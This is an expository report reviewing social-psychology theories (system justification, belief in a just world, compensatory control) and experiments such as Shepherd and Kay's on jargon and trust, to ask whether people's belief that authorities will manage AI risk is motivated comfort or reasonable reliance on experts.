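# System justification and the belief that authorities will manage AI risk

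## The theories: why people might want to believe that someone is in charge

A person who hears that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and who can neither judge the claim nor do much about it, may conclude that the government or the companies building the systems must be dealing with it. People sometimes express this by saying that there are "adults in the room". A reassuring belief of this kind holds that some authority is dealing adequately with a danger, so that one need not worry or act. The belief may be correct, and a person may hold it for good reasons, such as evidence that the authority is competent and honest. But social psychologists have long suspected that people hold such beliefs partly because they are comforting. Three of their theories are relevant: system justification, belief in a just world, and compensatory control. These theories grew out of research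 on stereotypes, reactions to innocent victims, and support for governments and religions, so applying them to AI takes some argument.

The belief that someone must be dealing with AI risk assumes that the authorities know of the danger, are able to manage it, and are trying to. The reassurance depends on all three, and any one can be false while the others are true. A ministry may have read the warnings but employ nobody who can evaluate an AI system. A company may have engineers who could make its product safer but assign them to other work. A motive that leads people to trust an authority's intentions need not also lead them to trust its skill.

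### System justification

The idea of system justification began as an attempt to explain stereotypes. Earlier theorists had argued that people use stereotypes to defend their own position (ego-justification) or their group's conduct (group-justification). Neither account explains why members of disadvantaged groups often accept unflattering stereotypes of themselves, or why groups with opposed interests tend to share the same stereotypes. Jost and Banaji (1994), in *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness*, therefore added a third process, system justification, by which people come to treat existing social arrangements as legitimate "even at the expense of personal and group interest". They wanted to explain cases such as women who feel they deserve less pay than men, and poor people who oppose redistribution.

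In 1994 the two psychologists attributed the stereotypes to the way people process information in an ideological environment, and contrasted this with explanations based on individual motivation. Jost (2019), in *A quarter century of system justification theory*, acknowledges that he and his colleagues did not directly investigate a motive to justify the system until several years after they had proposed the theory. The difference matters a good deal for AI. People who have absorbed from school and the news the idea that governments look after public safety will also assume that governments are managing the risks of AI, even if they feel no need for comfort. Only the motivated version of the theory predicts that people will hold on to this assumption because it comforts them. Whether a separate motive exists is disputed. Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023), in *A social identity model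 of system attitudes (SIMSA)*, explain the same behaviour without one.

The theory now has five main tenets, which Jost (2021) sets out in *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*. First, people are motivated, often without being aware of it, to defend and bolster the social, economic and political institutions around them. Second, the strength of this motive varies with the person and the situation. Third, justifying the system meets psychological needs. Fourth, it makes people feel better about the way things are. Fifth, it weakens the will to change things and may damage the self-esteem and health of the disadvantaged.

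The needs are epistemic (for certainty), existential (for safety from threat) and relational (for getting along with others and seeing the world as they do). Jost and a co-author had at first explained system justification only by its soothing effect, which he concedes was a weak explanation. As the philosopher Jon Elster had pointed out, an illusion's benefits to someone do not explain why they have it. The three needs are meant to supply the missing cause. To test this explanation, experimenters have put people under time pressure, distracted them or given them alcohol, all of which should make easy certainties more appealing. They have also reminded people of death or terrorism and made them feel excluded. In Jost's review, all of these tend to push people towards system-justifying positions. However, much of this evidence concerns conservative attitudes, which Jost counts as a form of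 system justification. If he is wrong to do so, the evidence is less relevant to trust in institutions.

The prospect of an AI catastrophe might engage each kind of need, because even specialists are uncertain about it, it could kill large numbers of people, and a person who brings it up risks looking odd. This is conjecture, but it is the reason to consider the theory here.

More direct evidence for the soothing effect comes from experiments that Jost describes, in which Goudarzi and colleagues showed people videos about homelessness while measuring skin conductance and the activity of the muscle that furrows the brow. Viewers who thought the economic system was unfair showed signs of distress, while those who thought it was fair reacted much as they did to neutral videos. In another study, by Wakslak and colleagues, participants who had read rags-to-riches stories felt less moral outrage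 and were less keen to volunteer or give money to help the disadvantaged. This second result is close to the effect the reassuring belief would need to have, which is to relieve people of both worry and the wish to act. But the videos and stories were about poverty, which could make people feel bad on behalf of others, and fear for oneself may work differently.

Researchers usually measure system justification with a questionnaire. The general scale has eight statements, which respondents rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 9 (agree strongly). One is "Most policies serve the greater good"; others are about whether society is fair on the whole and whether its members tend to end up with what they have earned. A 17-item scale covers the economy ("Economic positions are legitimate reflections of people's achievements"), and another eight-item scale covers relations between men and women. These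 statements are more about fairness and desert than about handling danger. The closest to a judgment of competence is "In general my country's political system operates as it should", which the anthropologist Jason Hickel quotes from a four-item version. In *Is your system fair?*, Hickel reports that in most of the 42 countries surveyed people did not regard their system as fair, with China as the exception. So even if people have a general motive to justify the system, they may not end up approving of it.

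Vesper, König and colleagues (2022), in *Is use of the general system justification scale across countries justified?*, tested the eight-item scale in Britain, Germany and France and then in 66 samples from 30 countries. They found that two countries with the same average score may differ in their level of system justification, so ranking countries by their averages is unreliable. They also report an objection from critics of the theory that the scale measures how people perceive the status quo, not whether they are motivated to defend it. A catalogue entry at the University of British Columbia's business school, UBC Sauder's *System Justification*, quotes the scale's designers, who also describe it as measuring "perceptions" of fairness and legitimacy. A high score therefore indicates that a person thinks well of society but doesn't explain why.

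People can also defend some parts of "the system" and not others. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Jost and his colleagues found that Americans who defended economic and gender inequality tended to support Donald Trump, while those who scored high on the general system justification scale tended to prefer Hillary Clinton. Someone may defend markets and despise the federal government, or the reverse. On AI, we should expect some people to trust the companies and others to trust the state.

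### When the motive should be strongest, and whether AI fits

Kay and Friesen (2011), in *On Social Stability and Social Change*, stress that people do not always justify their systems. They name four conditions that make it more likely: a threat to the system, dependence on it, being unable to leave it, and low personal control. Their cases come from politics, universities and pay. Applying the conditions to AI is an inference, and some fit better than others.

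Threats to a system may lead people to defend it. *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release on the article, gives two examples. Approval of President George W. Bush, Congress and the police rose sharply after September 11, 2001, and many people blamed the victims of Hurricane Katrina for their fate instead of admitting that the federal emergency agency had failed them. In laboratory experiments, some participants usually read that their society is in decline while others read that it is doing well, and the experimenter compares their answers to later questions. Jost lists 38 published experiments in which a threat or criticism led people to defend the system. The list includes only successes, so it doesn't show how often such experiments fail. The outcomes also vary widely, and include stereotypes of the powerful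 and the obese, a preference for domestic products, and men's romantic interest in traditional women. Ullrich and Cohrs ran the experiments closest to the subject of this report. They reminded people in Germany of terrorist attacks and found that they then judged their political and social system more legitimate.

A warning about AI is threatening both because it describes a harm to society and because it usually implies that governments and companies have let the danger grow. According to Jost, such criticism may turn people against a system in the long run but often makes them defensive at first. If he is right, some people who hear the warning will respond by thinking more highly of the authorities.

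System dependence is the sense that one's welfare rests on an institution that one cannot replace or do without. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which researchers made students feel dependent on their university. These students defended a funding policy when it came from the university but disapproved of the same policy when it came from the government. Students who felt dependent on the government did the opposite. Hardly anyone can inspect an AI system for themselves, so people depend almost entirely on others to do it. But the experiment suggests that people defend the particular institution on which they feel dependent. A person who thinks that only the companies understand their own systems should therefore come to trust the companies, but not necessarily the regulator.

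*No way out.* Participants in another study learned that men in their country earned 20% more than women. Those who felt that they could not emigrate were more inclined to attribute the gap to innate differences between the sexes than to an unfair system. Kristin Laurin, whose work Jost cites, found something similar outside the laboratory when Americans of both parties rated Trump's election more favourably a week after his inauguration than a week before it. AI seems an extreme case, since nobody can emigrate from a global catastrophe. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the participants in the pay study felt unable to leave the system they excused, whereas people who cannot escape the danger from AI can still think badly of the institutions in charge of it.

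*Low personal control.* The less control people feel over their own lives, the more, according to Kay and Friesen, they endorse systems and leaders that offer a sense of order. Jost cites related experiments in which people who had thought hard about feeling powerless became readier to accept racial disparities in criminal sentencing and the unequal distribution of wealth. An ordinary citizen has about as little control over the development of AI as over anything in public life, so this condition fits without much strain. (Kay and other colleagues had already made this idea into a theory of its own, compensatory control, discussed below.)

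Even if AI fit all four conditions well, that would not settle what people believe about it. Participants in these studies mostly approved of a policy or excused an inequality, and did not estimate whether an agency could contain a hazard. AI is also a change to the status quo, and Jost expects people motivated to defend existing arrangements to resist change unless they think it is inevitable or see it as a way of preserving the system. A strong system-justifier might therefore want to protect society from AI and demand that somebody stop it. Someone who thinks AI is inevitable has more reason, according to the theory, to accept it and the people in charge of it.

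### Belief in a just world

Belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve, is older than system justification theory and one of its sources. Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons ran the classic experiment at the University of Kentucky to learn how ordinary people come to terms with suffering they did not cause. They started from the idea that people need to see a fit between what they do and what happens to them, because otherwise they could hardly plan or act. Seeing an innocent person in pain threatens their sense of that fit. If they cannot stop the pain, one way to restore the fit is to decide that the victim is not such a good person.

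In Lerner and Simmons's study, *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"* (1966), 72 women students came in small groups for what they thought was research on reading emotional cues. For ten minutes they watched a fellow student on a monitor as she tried to memorise pairs of nonsense syllables and appeared to receive painful electric shocks for her mistakes. They were watching a recording of an accomplice, who received no shocks. The experimenters told each group something different about the victim's situation. The observers then rated her on 15 scales, such as likable–unlikable and mature–immature, on which they had already rated themselves. The score is the victim's rating minus the observer's rating of herself.

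| Group | What the observers believed when they rated the victim | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Their vote had moved her to paid work, without shocks, for the next session | 14 | −5.07 |
| Past event | The tape was an old one; they had met her, and she was well and had received money | 10 | −11.10 |
| End point | The experiment was over | 14 | −12.85 |
| Reward decision | They had voted, but did not know the result | 11 | −25.18 |
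| Midpoint | A second session of shocks would follow | 14 | −25.78 |
| Martyr | The experiment was over, but she had agreed to the shocks for the observers' sake | 9 | −34.00 |

Observers who expected to watch the victim receive more shocks thought much worse of her than observers who knew they had rescued her. Voting to help her made no difference unless observers knew that the help had arrived. Observers judged her most harshly when she had suffered for their benefit.

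The support for the theory is less complete than the table may suggest. Lerner and Simmons predicted that observers would reject the victim more if her suffering was going to continue than if it had ended, but the midpoint and end-point groups did not differ reliably on the main measure. The martyr result comes from nine people, and it fell just short of significance on a second measure of the victim's attractiveness. Lerner and Simmons also warned against extending the findings to men.

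Lerner and Simmons also sorted the students' written comments into those that approved of the experiment and those that condemned it, for example as cruel. Students who condemned it gave the victim an average score of −5.16, against −24.35 for students who approved. Students who criticized the people in charge seem to have had less need to disparage the victim. The comparison is only a correlation, and both groups had seen the same thing on the screen. Still, this result is the closest the experiment comes to system justification, because approval of an institution went together with a low opinion of the person it appeared to be hurting.

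Just-world theory bears less directly on AI risk. It concerns whether people get what they deserve, and none of the three claims in the reassuring belief is about that. A world could be perfectly just without any competent officials. At most, just-world belief would seem to make people feel that a catastrophe will not happen because humanity has done nothing to deserve one, or make them ready to blame the victims if something does go wrong. Zick Rubin and Letitia Anne Peplau mention a similar pair of reactions in *Who Believes in a Just World*, where people faced with others' suffering either deny it or see the victim as somehow deserving it. Denying the danger can be as comforting as thinking that someone is handling it. But people who deny the danger don't need anyone to handle it, and they would answer a survey differently from people who trust the authorities to do so.

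### Compensatory control

Compensatory control is the proposal that people who feel little personal control make up for it by believing that an outside power, such as a government or God, is in control. Kay, Gaucher, Napier and colleagues (2008) put it forward in *God and the Government* as a partial explanation of why support for governments and religions is often so high, and tested it with experiments and survey data from 67 countries. In their view, people need to believe that events do not happen at random. They usually meet this need by believing that they influence what happens to them. When that belief weakens, they can get much the same assurance from believing that someone else is in control.

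Kay, Whitson, Gaucher and colleagues (2009), in *Compensatory Control*, describe three ways people compensate for a lack of control. They may see patterns in noise or take up superstitions and conspiracy theories, defend the legitimacy of institutions that offer control, or believe in a God who intervenes in the world. *Step by Step* (2013) extends the model to belief in scientific progress. This belief is an obvious candidate when the danger is a technology, since a person may trust researchers to solve the problem in time without thinking about governments.

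Compensatory control theory overlaps with system justification, and Kay has worked on both, but they propose different causes. System justification covers anything that leads people to defend the existing order, such as hearing it criticized or depending on it, and people mostly defend it as fair and legitimate. Compensatory control has one cause, the loss of personal control, and its proponents maintain that threat or unpleasantness in general does not have the same effect. People gain a sense of order from it. An orderly world need not be fair, so the theory also differs from belief in a just world. A strict and arbitrary ruler, for example, would satisfy the need for control but offend people's sense of justice.

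For this reason, compensatory control best fits the claim that the authorities are able to manage AI, which the other two theories do least to explain. System justification better fits the claim that they are trying to, since people who think an institution is legitimate tend to believe it has decent aims. Both theories more or less presuppose that the authorities know of the danger, since an authority could hardly control a danger, or mean to, without having heard of it.

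The theory's main weakness as a prediction about AI is that one source of order can replace another. *Compensatory Control* describes these sources as substitutable, and *God or Country* describes belief in God and support for government as a hydraulic pair, in which one rises as the other falls. A religious person who feels helpless about AI may therefore get enough sense of order from believing in God and still distrust the government. Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023) write that people who feel little control look to "trusted others", spiritual or secular, which suggests that an institution with a bad reputation may not benefit. A helpless person who turns to a conspiracy theory will believe that someone is in charge of AI and knows exactly what it can do, but doesn't intend to protect people.

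## How to tell a comforting motive from reasonable reliance on experts

Someone may say that the government has AI under control for reasons other than a need for comfort. They may know something about the government, be guessing, or be fond of their country. The theories above predict a motivated belief, which a person holds more firmly than the evidence warrants because it meets a psychological need. Any of these could produce the same survey answer, so to show that a motive is at work, researchers have to find something that a motive would explain and the other explanations would not.

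### The ordinary explanations

Reasonable reliance means trusting an authority because of evidence that it is competent and honest. Airline passengers know that crashes are rare, that investigators look into them, and that airlines lose money when things go wrong. This is good evidence about aviation even for someone who knows no aerodynamics. A citizen may then reason that governments made flying safe and will probably do the same for AI. The argument is weak if AI has no comparable investigators or safety record, but a person can make it without wanting to be comforted. Reasonable reliance should also extend to bad news, so someone who relies on AI specialists ought to take their warnings as seriously as their assurances.

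People can also say that authorities will manage AI risk simply because they know little about it. Many probably don't wonder who is responsible for AI until a pollster asks them. Most dangers they know of have an agency responsible for them, so they guess that this one does too. If they are wrong, a single accurate news report should be enough to correct them, whereas someone who needs the belief for comfort would resist the correction.

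A third explanation, diffusion of responsibility, comes from experiments that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Students sat alone in separate rooms and talked over an intercom until one of the other speakers, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought only they could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people could hear it too. Students in the second group could not tell what the others were doing, so they could assume somebody had already gone. People who hear a warning about AI are in a similar position, since millions of others have heard it too. But diffusion of responsibility explains inaction better than it explains reassurance. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms were visibly nervous and asked the experimenter whether the victim was being looked after.

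People may also think well of their government because it is theirs. *Do Superordinate Identification and Temporal/Social Comparisons Independently Predict Citizens' System Trust?* (Caricati, Owuamalam and Bonetti, 2021) analysed the answers of 55,721 people in 40 countries to the World Values Survey. Those who felt close to their country had more confidence in its government, parliament, political parties and courts. So did those who had higher incomes and those who were better off than their parents had been at the same age. The associations were mostly weak, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether attachment to the country leads to trust or the other way round. Attachment also poorly explains differences between countries. Egyptians felt closest to their country, but they tied with Peruvians for the lowest average confidence in national institutions.

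Unlike the other explanations, patriotism can't explain trust in foreign AI developers. Attachment to one's country might lead a French person to trust French regulators, but it gives them no reason to trust an American company. So if people who feel helpless also come to trust foreign developers, that trust has another cause.

### How much should silence reassure?

An example with invented numbers shows where reasonable reliance can go wrong. Someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the authorities are handling AI risk well, then notices that no official has raised the alarm. Suppose officials stay silent 90% of the time when they are handling the risk well and 60% of the time when they are not, perhaps because they have missed the problem or do not want to admit it.

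In a hypothetical set of 200 such situations, the risk is well handled in 100. Officials stay silent in 90 of the good cases and 60 of the bad ones, so the risk is well handled in 90 of the 150 silent cases. Silence should therefore raise the person's estimate that the risk is well handled from 50% to 60%. If failing officials instead stayed silent only 10% of the time, the risk would be well handled in 90 of 100 silent cases, and the estimate should rise to 90%.

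Under Bayes' theorem, we multiply the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities of silence. In the first case the ratio is 0.9 to 0.6, so even odds become 3 to 2. In the second it is 0.9 to 0.1, so even odds become 9 to 1. The same arithmetic gives the effect of an alarm. The middle row of the table is for a person who doesn't know which sort of officials they have and gives each sort an even chance.

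| How often failing officials stay silent (invented) | Estimate that the risk is well handled, after silence | The same estimate, after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 35% | 72% | 13% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

A person can reasonably be 90% confident that authorities will manage a risk if they have good grounds for thinking that officials would speak up when failing. People probably have such grounds in aviation, but they may be making a mistake if they assume the same about AI without checking.

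The error can grow over time if someone treats every quiet month as fresh evidence and multiplies the odds by 3/2 each time. After six months they would be 92% confident, even on the less flattering assumption about officials. But if officials are silent because they have nobody able to evaluate an AI system, they will be silent next month for the same reason, so the later months add almost no evidence.

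A comforting motive could make the starting estimate too high, make the flattering assumption about officials feel obvious, or discourage the person from checking it. Ignorance could do all of this too, so even a badly mistaken estimate doesn't show that the person had such a motive.

### What a motive would predict

If the belief is a comfort, making people feel more helpless should make them trust an authority more, even though they have learned nothing new about its competence. The calculation above doesn't depend on how helpless a person feels. A helpless person does have good reason to *defer*, as a passenger who can't fly leaves the flying to the pilot, but no reason to think the pilot is any better at it. Researchers have to ask about the authority's ability, because a question about who should make the decisions will also pick up sensible deference. Choosing at random who is made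 to feel helpless also helps, because people who feel helpless in ordinary life tend to differ from others in income, education and many other things that affect trust.

The motive should also raise trust most when the threat is near, because people want more comfort about a catastrophe expected next year than about one expected next century. A nearer danger gives someone who relies reasonably on experts more reason to check up on them, because the stakes are higher, but it doesn't make the experts more able. This prediction is hard to test outside the laboratory because governments usually do more as a danger approaches, and citizens who hear about it may trust the government more for having acted. An emergency can also make people feel more attached to their country, which could raise their trust too.

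People who want to keep a belief have a reason to avoid information that might disprove it. But most people who know little about AI policy have a good reason not to learn more, because it takes time and they could do little with what they learned. Stronger evidence of a comforting motive would be people turning down a short, free report on whether a regulator was doing its job, but accepting one they expected to praise the regulator. Refusing to read anything about AI would show only that the subject bores or upsets them.

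Finally, we would expect people who hold a belief for comfort to discount bad news about the authority. Reasonable people can do much the same, since anyone with solid evidence that an agency is competent will doubt an anonymous rumour that it isn't. The table offers a stricter test. A person whose estimate rose from 50% to 90% because officials were silent has assumed that failing officials nearly always speak up. On that assumption, an alarm would have lowered the estimate to 10%. If the person instead explains the alarm away, their confidence was never really based on the silence. A researcher could test for this by asking people what an alarm would mean and then showing them one.

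The effect of helplessness seems the hardest of these to explain in any other way. People also dismiss criticism of their country out of loyalty and leave reports unread because they are busy. But neither loyalty nor ignorance obviously explains why people would think a regulator more skilful after an experimenter reminds them how little they control.

### The dispute over a separate motive

Social psychologists have argued for years over a similar problem, usually using inequality as the example. In 2003 Jost and several colleagues proposed that people at the bottom of society may, under some conditions, defend it more than people at the top. The system puts people at the bottom at a disadvantage, yet they help to keep it going by putting up with it, and this contradiction is uncomfortable. They could reduce the discomfort by deciding that the system is fair. If the poor did generally approve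 of the system more than the rich do, self-interest could hardly explain it, and the case for a separate motive would be much stronger.

The prediction, now known as the status–legitimacy hypothesis, has found little support in large surveys. Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested it on the American National Election Studies, the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, with 151,794 respondents in all. The average effect was usually close to zero or the opposite of the one predicted. Brandt also used differences in inequality and civil liberties to check whether the effect appeared where, according to the theory, the contradiction should hurt most, and found at best weak evidence that it did. FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists Brandt's study as a failed replication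 of the 2003 article.

Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020) later collected new data from 12,788 people in 30 countries for *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*. They looked at eight factors, such as low self-esteem or a belief that the social hierarchy is stable, that might lead people of lower status to see society as more legitimate than people of higher status do. Overall, people who placed themselves higher in society saw it as more legitimate. Some of the factors weakened this tendency, but none reversed it.

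These results count against the strongest version of system justification theory but are compatible with a weaker one. Poor people have more bad experiences with institutions, so they have good reason to trust institutions less. They could still have a motive to defend the system. The surveys show only that it usually doesn't outweigh those experiences.

The social identity model of system attitudes goes further and drops the motive. Its proponents, Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin, Russell Spears and Luca Caricati, accept that disadvantaged people sometimes support the system. *Addressing Evidential and Theoretical Inconsistencies in System-Justification Theory*, which introduced the model, gives three reasons: they may be passively reflecting social reality, favouring a larger group they belong to (such as the nation), or hoping that their own group will rise within the system. Rubin and colleagues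 later extended the list to eight, including conformity to the group's norms and a wish not to look resentful. They trace all eight to the need for a positive view of one's group and the need for "social accuracy".

Social accuracy is easy to confuse with reasonable reliance on experts. In this model, people are socially accurate when their view of the social order matches the wider group's consensus. A person who shares a general belief that regulators understand AI would be socially accurate even if that belief were false. Reasonable reliance depends on evidence about the regulators themselves, and a consensus justifies reliance only to the extent that it was based on such evidence.

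The two theories differ most clearly over people who identify strongly with a disadvantaged group. System justification theory predicts that they will support the system less, because loyalty to the group conflicts with supporting it. The social identity model mostly predicts that they will support it more, provided they see the hierarchy as stable and legitimate. As indirect support, Rubin and his co-authors cite a study of 590 African Americans in Newark and Cleveland who had been involved in criminal cases. Those who described their neighbourhoods as more cohesive also saw the police, courts and prisons as more legitimate.

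Jost, Bertin and colleagues (2023) replied with six objections. One is that the model presupposes what it is meant to explain, since most of its hypotheses apply only to people who already see the system as legitimate and stable. They also argue that it conflates recognising a difference in status with believing that the difference is justified, and that it can't explain why only some members of a group defend the system. They would accept a combined theory that includes both group loyalty and the motive to defend or challenge the status quo.

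Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023) reply in *Social identity explanations of system justification* that neither theory explains how existing arrangements came to seem legitimate, and that historians and sociologists should explain this. That may be a fair division of labour, but it doesn't answer the objection for anyone who wants to know why people came to trust the authorities on AI. They also concede that they have not yet measured the need for social accuracy and have no direct evidence for it. But they point out that Jost's camp now accepts that group loyalty explains some cases of support among the disadvantaged, and they ask it to identify the cases that only a separate motive can explain.

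Jost and his co-authors complained that the social identity experiments were too small. Rubin and his co-authors agreed that this was true of some of their own work, but also cited a review that had found system justification experiments testing complicated three-way interactions on 44, 49 and 59 people. Samples of that size are far too small to detect such effects reliably.

In *Why do women support socio‐economic systems that favour men more?*, the social identity researchers Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues ran a larger test, with three experiments and 1,100 women in total. If a separate system-justification motive exists, women should be readier to defend a system that favours men when nothing reminds them of their interests as women. The researchers found no consistent sign of this. Women who identified strongly with other women supported the system mostly when they were hopeful about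 future equality. The editorial *Exploring system justification phenomenon among disadvantaged individuals* describes two further studies, in which group interest explained support for Brexit and for a Trump administration better than the needs for certainty and safety that Jost appeals to.

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification*, combined 359 correlations from 84 papers, with 395,855 participants. The correlation between identifying with a group and justifying the system depended heavily on the kind of group:

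| Identification with | Average correlation with system justification |
|---|---|
| One's nation | 0.33 |
| A smaller group, such as one's gender or university | 0.08 |
| A politicised group, such as feminists | −0.31 |
| Any group, among people of high status | 0.19 |
| Any group, among people of low status | 0.01 |

The correlation of 0.01 fits neither theory, since one predicted a negative correlation for low-status groups and the other generally predicted a positive one. When Caricati and colleagues looked only at non-political identities in hierarchies that have changed little, such as social class, they found a small positive correlation (0.11), as their own model predicts. They found no reliable correlation in hierarchies that have been changing, such as those of gender and race.

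National identification had the clearest result. Even among low-status groups, its correlation with system justification was 0.31, although this comes from only 15 of the correlations. The meta-analysis is by five researchers on the social identity side of the dispute, who read the finding as people favouring their own nation. Jost and his colleagues now say they would expect this result too. We can't tell from the data which reading is right, because none of the studies manipulated identification directly. People may defend their institutions because they love their country, or feel closer to their country because they think its institutions are good.

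### How much of this concerns competence

Very little of the dispute is about whether institutions can do their jobs, since most of the measures used in it, like the general system justification scale, are about fairness. Of the 359 correlations in the meta-analysis, 187 concern society in general and only 28 concern the government or other parts of the state. One of the statements in that last group, "Italian laws are enforced based on accurate information", relates to how well officials work, but none of the sample statements is about whether an institution can contain a danger.

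The 40-country survey comes closer, because it asks about confidence in government. But a person may lack confidence in parliament because its members are corrupt or because they are incompetent, and would give the same answer in either case. A standard question in the American National Election Studies has a similar problem. It asks how often one can trust the government in Washington to "do what is right", and *Political Trust*, a review article, reports that critics find the phrase vague. A citizen who thinks the government is well-meaning but incompetent on AI would struggle to answer.

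The dispute also concerns disadvantaged groups, whereas helplessness about AI has little to do with status. A rich lawyer can't inspect an AI system any better than a cleaner can. The failure of the status–legitimacy hypothesis is therefore weak evidence about whether helplessness makes people trust the authorities. Compensatory control theory also doesn't require people to have a separate motive to justify the system. Even if Rubin and his colleagues are right that nobody defends a system for its own sake, people who feel helpless could still turn to the government for a sense of order.

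The dispute gives researchers on AI a reason to rule out national identification as a rival explanation. Its correlation of 0.33 with system justification means that the two share about a tenth of their variance, which is enough to mislead researchers who ignore it. If helpless people trusted their government more on AI, researchers would want to know how close those people felt to their country. They would also want to ask separately whether people think the government means well and whether they think it can manage the risk.

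## Experiments: does feeling ignorant or helpless raise trust in government?

The experiments that come closest to testing whether helplessness makes people see an authority as more capable are about energy and the economy. In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, the psychologists Shepherd and Kay (2012) predicted that many people who don't understand a serious public problem would trust the government to deal with it and avoid hearing more about it.

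They explain this as a chain in which people who can't follow an issue feel helpless, and so feel dependent on the government to handle it. Thinking badly of a government they depend on is uncomfortable, so they come to trust it more. Learning about the issue might weaken this trust, so they avoid information that could turn out to be bad, which keeps them ignorant and feeling dependent.

In *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 film about climate change, Al Gore rides a lift almost to the ceiling to show how far carbon dioxide levels are likely to rise. He presumably hoped the size of the problem would move people to act. Shepherd and Kay suspect that some of the people who knew least about climate change avoided the film because it might have shown them that the government did not have the problem under control.

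Shepherd and Kay accept that ignorance may make people feel dependent without any motive. They think a motive is at work in the next two steps, when people go from feeling dependent to trusting the government, and from trusting it to avoiding information.

### Jargon and trust

In the first study, 48 Canadian students read about plasma toroid fusion and electrodynamic fusion, two experimental energy sources that Shepherd and Kay chose because they are so obscure. Some students read plain descriptions and others read descriptions full of jargon. All of them then read that several agencies, such as Natural Resources Canada, deal with the country's energy plans, and that scientists, politicians and policymakers work in them. Finally, they rated how much they trusted the agencies to manage each energy source properly and deal with any problems.

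The jargon made the students who read it feel more ignorant. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated their understanding at 3.28 on average, compared with 5.24 among students who read the plain version. They also trusted the agencies more, at 6.31 compared with 5.39. Shepherd and Kay point out that this is odd, since a more complicated technology should, if anything, be harder to manage.

Unlike the questionnaires about fairness, these questions are largely about ability, and the students had learned nothing new about the agencies. So the result looks like what a desire for comfort would produce. But the two groups had read different descriptions of the technology. Students who read the technical one may have inferred that some scientists already understand this kind of fusion well and that the agencies can consult them. The plain description may also have made it easier to think of what could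 go wrong. Either effect could explain the gap in trust without a desire for comfort.

The second study, with 46 students, was about cellulosic biofuel, a fuel made from plant fibre. Shepherd and Kay tested whether a sense of dependence linked ignorance to trust, and they measured it with pictures. Each picture showed characters labelled "public" and "government", and the students rated how well it represented the relationship between the two. Students who had read the jargon rated the pictures of dependence as more accurate than the other students did (5.13 against 4.28), but the two groups rated the pictures of affection and equality much the same. Those who had read the jargon also trusted the agencies more (5.37 against 4.53).

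The students then rated a procedure in which scientists and engineers give advice but politicians make the final decisions on energy. Those who had read the jargon rated it higher, with an average of 4.17 against 3.37. This is hard to explain if the jargon simply drew attention to expertise, since a student who concludes that biofuel is a matter for specialists should want politicians to have less say. Still, both averages are below the midpoint of 5, so the jargon made students less opposed to the procedure but did not lead them to favor it overall. Some students may also have rated the procedure higher out of sensible deference.

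Shepherd and Kay used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the jargon's effect on trust passed through dependence. Consistent with their account, students who had read the jargon felt more dependent, and students who felt more dependent trusted the agencies more. But the experimenters controlled only which description each student read, not how dependent the student felt. A student who already trusts the government may find it easier to picture the public relying on it. The jargon could also have raised dependence and trust separately. In either case, a mediation analysis might suggest that dependence raised trust even if it did not.

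The earlier experiment with university students is better evidence for this link, because the researchers changed how dependent the students felt on their university. They did not ask about competence, though.

### Turning away from bad news

The next two studies are about avoidance. In the third study, 163 Americans rated how complicated they found the management of natural resources, for example whether it was "above my head". They then read that the United States had either 240 years of recoverable oil left or only 40. Finally, they rated statements such as "I would rather not know just how bad it is".

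People who found the subject more complicated were more inclined to avoid learning about an oil shortage, but mainly if they had read that it was near. Among those who read that 40 years of oil were left, the standardized slope was 0.41, meaning that someone one standard deviation higher in perceived complexity was, on average, 0.41 standard deviations higher in avoidance. Among those who read that 240 years were left, the slope was 0.12, which chance could easily explain. The difference between the two slopes only just reached significance (p = .05).

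Shepherd and Kay take this as evidence of a motive, since ignorance went with avoidance only when there was something to fear. They measured perceived complexity instead of changing it, so people who found oil confusing may have differed in other ways, such as disliking politics. That dislike should have shown up in both groups, though, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. The wording of the questions could explain it, because a person who has just read that there is enough oil for 240 years has little bad news to avoid and may not know how to interpret a question about how bad things are.

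The fourth study came closer to observing what people choose to read. In early 2011, when the American economy was still recovering from recession, 197 Americans read either a simple explanation of how the economy works, taken from a blog, or an extract from an economics book that described it as a complex, nonlinear system. They said how much the recession affected them, then rated their interest in nine articles from the headlines alone. They believed that they might have to read one of the articles and that their ratings would help decide which.

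Three of the headlines were optimistic ("Economy: The Worst is Behind Us"), three were gloomy ("7 Problems That Could Derail the Global Recovery") and three were vague ("Tracking the US Economy"). After the simple explanation, people who felt more affected by the recession were more interested in the gloomy and vague articles, but this connection disappeared after the difficult explanation. Among those who felt most affected, people who had read the difficult text were more inclined to avoid gloomy and vague articles than people who had read the simple one. There was no reliable difference for optimistic articles.

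This is close to the test suggested earlier, which would use favourable and unfavourable reports on a regulator, but the headlines were about the economy and only indirectly about the government. People worried about their jobs may avoid bad economic news because it upsets them, whatever they think of the government.

Shepherd and Kay tried to address this by asking 62 other people how much each article sounded likely to challenge the idea that the government can manage the economy. On a scale from 1 to 9, the optimistic headlines scored 3.03, the vague ones 3.46 and the gloomy ones 4.80, so the vague articles were much closer to the optimistic ones. Yet among the people most affected by the recession, the difficult text increased avoidance of vague articles about as much as avoidance of gloomy ones. If people were avoiding articles to protect their faith in the government, we would expect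 a much smaller increase for the vague ones. Another possible explanation is that people who have just struggled through an economics book don't want to read "2011 Economy 101" afterwards. But boredom alone would not explain why the effect appeared only among people who felt affected by the recession.

Among people who felt less affected, the difficult text increased interest in the gloomy articles. Participants read about the economy before saying how affected they felt, so the text may have influenced their answers.

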